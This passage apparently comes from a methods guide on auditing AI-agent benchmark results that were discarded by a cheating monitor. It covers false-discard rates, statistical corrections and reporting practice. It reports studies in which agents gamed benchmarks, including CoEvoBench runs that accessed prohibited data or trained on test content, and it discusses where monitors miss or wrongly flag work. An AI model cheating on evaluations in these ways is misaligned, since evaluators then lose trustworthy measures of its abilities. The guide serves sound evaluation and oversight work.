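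With only 30 discards checked, the 95% interval for the share that were valid runs from about 17% to 53%, or from 23 to 71 attempts. That calculation assumes the 30 were sampled from an unlimited supply. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for a fixed group, where uncertainty shrinks as more of the group is checked. These formulas narrow the interval to about 20% to 50%.

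If 855 unflagged attempts were also valid, 45 valid discards out of 900 valid attempts would be a false-discard rate of 5%. Across the wider interval for the discards, the rate would range from about 2.6% to 7.7%.

The audit can also be used to correct the score. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 attempts passed the screen and succeeded, so the score is 0.400 when discards count as failures. Suppose also that six of the 10 valid discards in the audit succeeded and four were honest failures. The six successes represent 6 × 4.5 = 27 successes among all the discards, which raises the score to 0.427. Allowing for sampling error in the audit, the corrected score could be from about 0.410 to 0.452. Counting all 10 valid discards as successes would overcorrect, because an honest attempt can still fail.

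If checking a discard costs $50, the same as executing a trace in the earlier example, this audit costs $1,500, about a quarter of the $5,750 that the screen saved. A larger benchmark doesn't need a proportionally larger audit. If about a third of discards are valid, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 53 checks for 135 discards and about 81 for 1,350.

The evaluator may check some kinds of discard more often than others, as long as each discard's chance of being checked is known. For example, if the audit includes half of the discarded long traces and a sixth of the short ones, each audited long trace counts as two and each short one as six. Tang and colleagues tested running a small pilot audit and then concentrating on the groups where errors seem most common. In simulations, this reduced the estimate's typical error by only about 4%, even when errors were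 strongly concentrated. On real patient records, it wasn't consistently better than plain random sampling, so a plain random sample is a sensible default.

It is more important to check every sampled discard. If reviewers skip the traces that are hard to judge, the traces they do check are no longer a random sample. In another simulation, Tang and colleagues made patients who had the disease slightly more likely to be checked, which biased the estimated detection rate and made its intervals less reliable.

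### When the audit finds no mistakes

An audit of 30 discards that finds no valid work doesn't show that the false-discard rate is zero. If a share $p$ of all discards were valid, the chance of missing them in $n$ random checks would be about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the *rule of three*, which says that the 95% upper limit is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 30 checks, the limit is 10%, or about 13 of the 135 discards. Tang and colleagues' exact method for a fixed group also gives 13, though it uses a slightly stricter confidence level. To lower the limit to 1%, the evaluator would need to check about 300 discards and find no false discards among them.

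This limit is a share of the discards. The false-discard rate is the share of valid attempts that were discarded, so if 13 discards were valid and 855 valid attempts had passed, it would be only 1.5%.

### Correcting a total with known error rates

An evaluator who already knows how often the monitor errs can estimate the true amount of cheating without checking any new traces. With *sensitivity* as the catch rate and *specificity* as one minus the false-discard rate, the correction is

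$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, the monitor catches 90% of cheats and flags 5% of valid work. If $b$ is the true share of cheats, the flagged share is $0.90b + 0.05(1-b)$, which simplifies to $0.05 + 0.85b$. The monitor flagged 13.5% of traces, so

$$b = \frac{0.135 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.085}{0.85} = 10\%.$$

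Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language-model judges because it still works when the base rate changes. The monitor flagged 6.7% of the better-behaved agent's traces, and the same formula gives the correct rate of 2%.

The result is sensitive to errors in the rates, though. If the evaluator took the specificity to be 93% instead of 95%, the estimates would be 7.8% for the first agent and slightly below zero for the second.

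Measuring the rates also takes many labels. If the evaluator had estimated them from 100 cheating and 100 valid traces, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give a margin of about 5 percentage points on either side of the 10%. Using about 165 valid and 35 cheating traces would reduce the margin to 4.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false flags. If people instead labelled 200 of the 1,000 traces at random and ignored the monitor, the margin would be about 4 points. The correction is most useful when the evaluator can reuse the same labels for many agents or when the judge is very accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based on the same number of labels alone.

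The formula corrects only a total. It implies that 90 of the 135 discards were cheats and 45 were valid, but it doesn't identify the 45. It also doesn't show how many of them succeeded, so the score could be anywhere from 0.400 to 0.445. Somebody has to go back to the traces to recover a lost task or a discarded best attempt.

### Error rates that don't carry over

Reusing error rates is safe only if the monitor is equally accurate on the new agent's work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing traces labelled by experts. Three language-model judges failed to recognise 12% to 16% of the successful attempts among the shortest third of traces, and 52% to 82% among the longest third. If the judges had been used as failure screens, those valid traces would have been discarded.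 Length may not be the cause, since long traces can differ in other ways, but an agent that produces more of them would still lose more valid work.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents that produced different kinds of traces. Correcting all four agents' results with a single pair of error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points, and the resulting ranking of the agents was wrong in all 250 repetitions. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's attempts instead, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points.

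Their method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, combines the monitor's verdicts with a random audit. The evaluator predicts the outcome of every trace from the verdict and other recorded facts, then uses the audit to correct the predictions. Suppose the evaluator expected 20% of the 135 discards to be valid, or 27. It would then expect six valid traces among the 30 audited discards, but the audit found 10. The extra four represent 4 × 4.5 = 18 more valid discards, so the corrected total is 27 + 18 = 45, the same as before. Because of this correction, bad predictions don't bias the estimate, while predictions that accurately distinguish between traces make it more precise.

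A judge's error rates can change even between versions of the same agent. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three language models judge the code changes that 35 versions of a coding agent submitted for 250 software bugs, and compared the verdicts with test results. The judges' uncorrected estimates of the difference between an old and a new version were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points.

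The judges were also weak. They typically accepted between 40% and 66% of the failed changes, so the denominator in the correction was only about 0.2 to 0.4. Dividing by such a small number turns a modest change in the error rates into a large error in the corrected result. Li recommends labelling both versions' work on the same randomly chosen tasks. In simulated audits on AgentRewardBench, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 89.8% of the time with 20 tasks and 93.3% with 40, so about 40 tasks is a reasonable minimum.

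Evaluators should also set the size of an audit before it starts. If they keep checking results and stop once the interval looks decisive, they are more likely to stop on a chance result. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 attempts each, recalculating the interval after every attempt. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, an interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5% but was wider.

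### Remedies and the errors they leave

A random audit corrects the totals, but an evaluator who needs individual results has to resolve each flag. People can review all of them, as Green and colleagues did in the SAT study before repeating the seven runs with confirmed violations. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same in *CoEvoBench*, where the runs were longer and more expensive. They gave five language models 24 hours and four GPUs to improve a small agent by training its model or rewriting its scaffold. Each language model made three attempts in each of five areas, for 75 runs.

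Another agent then audited the full record of every run, including commands, file access, training data and network logs. Its possible verdicts were "confirmed", "blocked", "not found in scope" and "insufficient evidence", and only "confirmed" counted as a violation. The researchers reviewed all the evidence it flagged and confirmed violations in 22 of the 75 runs. This review protects runs without violations from the auditor's false flags, but the number of confirmed violations doesn't show how many flags were false.

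Xiao and colleagues kept the 22 runs but replaced each trained model with the original one, then tested it with the scaffold that the language model had written. They found no test content in any scaffold, so replacing the models removed the contaminated part of the work. It may also have removed some valid work, because all 22 runs had accessed prohibited data but only six were found to have trained on it.

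They also calculated the scores under a stricter rule that gave the 22 runs no credit for any improvement.

| Language model | Confirmed violations in 15 runs | Score when the scaffold is kept | Score with no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 6 | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 7.9% | 5.5% |

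The ranking is the same under both rules, so readers can trust the ranking without agreeing on the right penalty. Once the evaluator has the runs, publishing both columns takes almost no extra work.

A second monitor costs less than human review. *OmniStepBench* (2026) uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output, and a judge from a different model family to examine the evidence. The second judge either keeps the score or sets it to zero, so it can remove undeserved credit but can't restore credit that the first judge wrongly withheld. To recover false discards, an evaluator would have to send the traces flagged by the first monitor to the second and let it clear them.

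Running the same monitor several times and taking a majority vote can increase false discards. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting strengthens whichever answer the monitor usually gives. If the monitor accepts an unusual kind of valid work only 30% of the time, a majority vote over three independent runs would accept it about 22% of the time.

Replacing each flagged attempt with a new one doesn't remove the bias, although it keeps the number of results constant. If the evaluator repeats flagged attempts until each one passes the screen, the expected score is the success rate among unflagged attempts, the same as if the evaluator had left the discards out. An agent that uses an unusual but valid method may be flagged every time, or may pass only when it happens to use a more conventional one. Reruns are safer after people have confirmed the violations, because valid attempts then keep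 their original results.

An evaluator can also use the monitor to decide the order of execution, running the least suspicious attempts first. If the budget eventually covers every attempt, no valid work is lost. Otherwise, the attempts that never run are effectively discarded, and the evaluator should audit a random sample of them.

For the 135 flagged traces, the remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | Extra work | Error that remains |
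|---|---|---|
| People review every flag | 135 expert reviews | Reviewers' mistakes |
| A second monitor reads every flagged trace | 135 readings | Valid work that both monitors flag |
| A new attempt replaces each flagged one | At least 135 new attempts | The bias from leaving discards out |
| Flagged attempts run last | Up to 135 executions | None from the screen if the queue is finished |
| Random audit with weighting | 30 checks | Sampling error; most valid discards are still lost |

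For a cheating screen, the first two remedies don't find cheats that the monitor missed, and if flagged attempts are run last, someone still has to decide which high scores are legitimate. If expert time is scarce, a reasonable approach is to have a second monitor clear the obvious false flags, then audit a random sample of what is still discarded.

### Checking only one side of the verdict

Reviewing rejected attempts can reveal a lot about a scoring system, but it can't show whether the overall score is too high or too low. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 traces that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents had used websites and desktop software, and programs had produced most of the verdicts by comparing an answer or the computer's final state with what the task required.

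Two language models labelled all 150 traces independently. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' answers, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

| Finding | Traces | Share of the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent succeeded and the scorer rejected it | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| Unclear from the evidence | 5 | 3.3% |

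In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In one case, the scorer rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. In another, the task was to display the battery percentage on a machine that had no battery data. Rerunning the agent wouldn't fix either verdict, because the faults were in the scorer and the task.

The relevant figure for false discards is the 10.7% of rejections that were valid work. Calculating the false-discard rate also requires the number of valid attempts the scorers accepted. Suppose a scorer rejects 600 of 1,000 attempts and 10.7% of those rejections are wrong, so it discards about 64 valid attempts. If its 400 acceptances are all correct, the false-discard rate is 64/464, or 14%. If it instead rejects 900 attempts and correctly accepts 100, the same 10.7% gives a false-discard rate of 49%.

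Some acceptances might also be wrong. If 80 of the 400 accepted attempts had really failed, there would be 320 + 64 = 384 true successes. The reported score of 40% would be too high, even though the scorer had rejected 64 valid attempts. Dong and colleagues didn't sample any accepted attempts, and they say their audit can't estimate how many were wrong.

A cheating screen therefore needs a sample of unflagged traces as well as an audit of discards. But a small sample gives a poor estimate when missed cheats are rare. If the evaluator in the running example checked 60 of the 865 unflagged traces and found one cheat, the estimate would be 14 missed cheats, with an interval from 1 to about 77. Tang and colleagues found the same problem with patient records. A program had detected 63% of breast cancer recurrences within three years, but when they simulated audits of 125 patients the program had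 cleared, estimates of that rate mostly ranged from 45% to 87%.

Auditors also need complete records. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one language model found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. An audit based on incomplete records can make a screen look more accurate than it is. Human auditors disagree with each other too. On the 104 traces that everyone labelled, one group judged 13.5% of the failure verdicts wrong, and the other judged 20.2% wrong.

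### What to report

Readers can judge a screened result if the evaluator publishes the following:

- The monitor's model and version, its prompt, what it read, and the rule or calibrated threshold that turned its answers into flags.
- The number of attempts, flags, discards and missing verdicts for each agent. A total for all agents could hide a monitor that mostly flags one of them.
- Whether discards counted as failures, dropped out of the average or were replaced by new attempts, and the score under at least one other rule.
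- How many discards were audited, how they were chosen, who checked them and with what evidence. For a cheating screen, the same details for a sample of unflagged traces.
- The number of valid discards found, and the estimated false-discard rate with its interval. If the rate comes from another agent or an older version, the report should say so.
- The score before and after correction.
- Any task that lost all its attempts, and any discarded attempt that would have been an agent's only success on a task or its best result, if the evaluator knows of one.

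The evaluator should also keep the discarded traces and their accompanying files so that others can repeat the audit. For the running example, the evaluator would report that the monitor flagged 135 of 1,000 attempts, and that a random audit of 30 of these found 10 that had kept the rules, six of which had succeeded. The score is 40.0% with discards counted as failures and 42.7% after correction, with a 95% interval of 41.0% to 45.2% that reflects the audit's sampling error.
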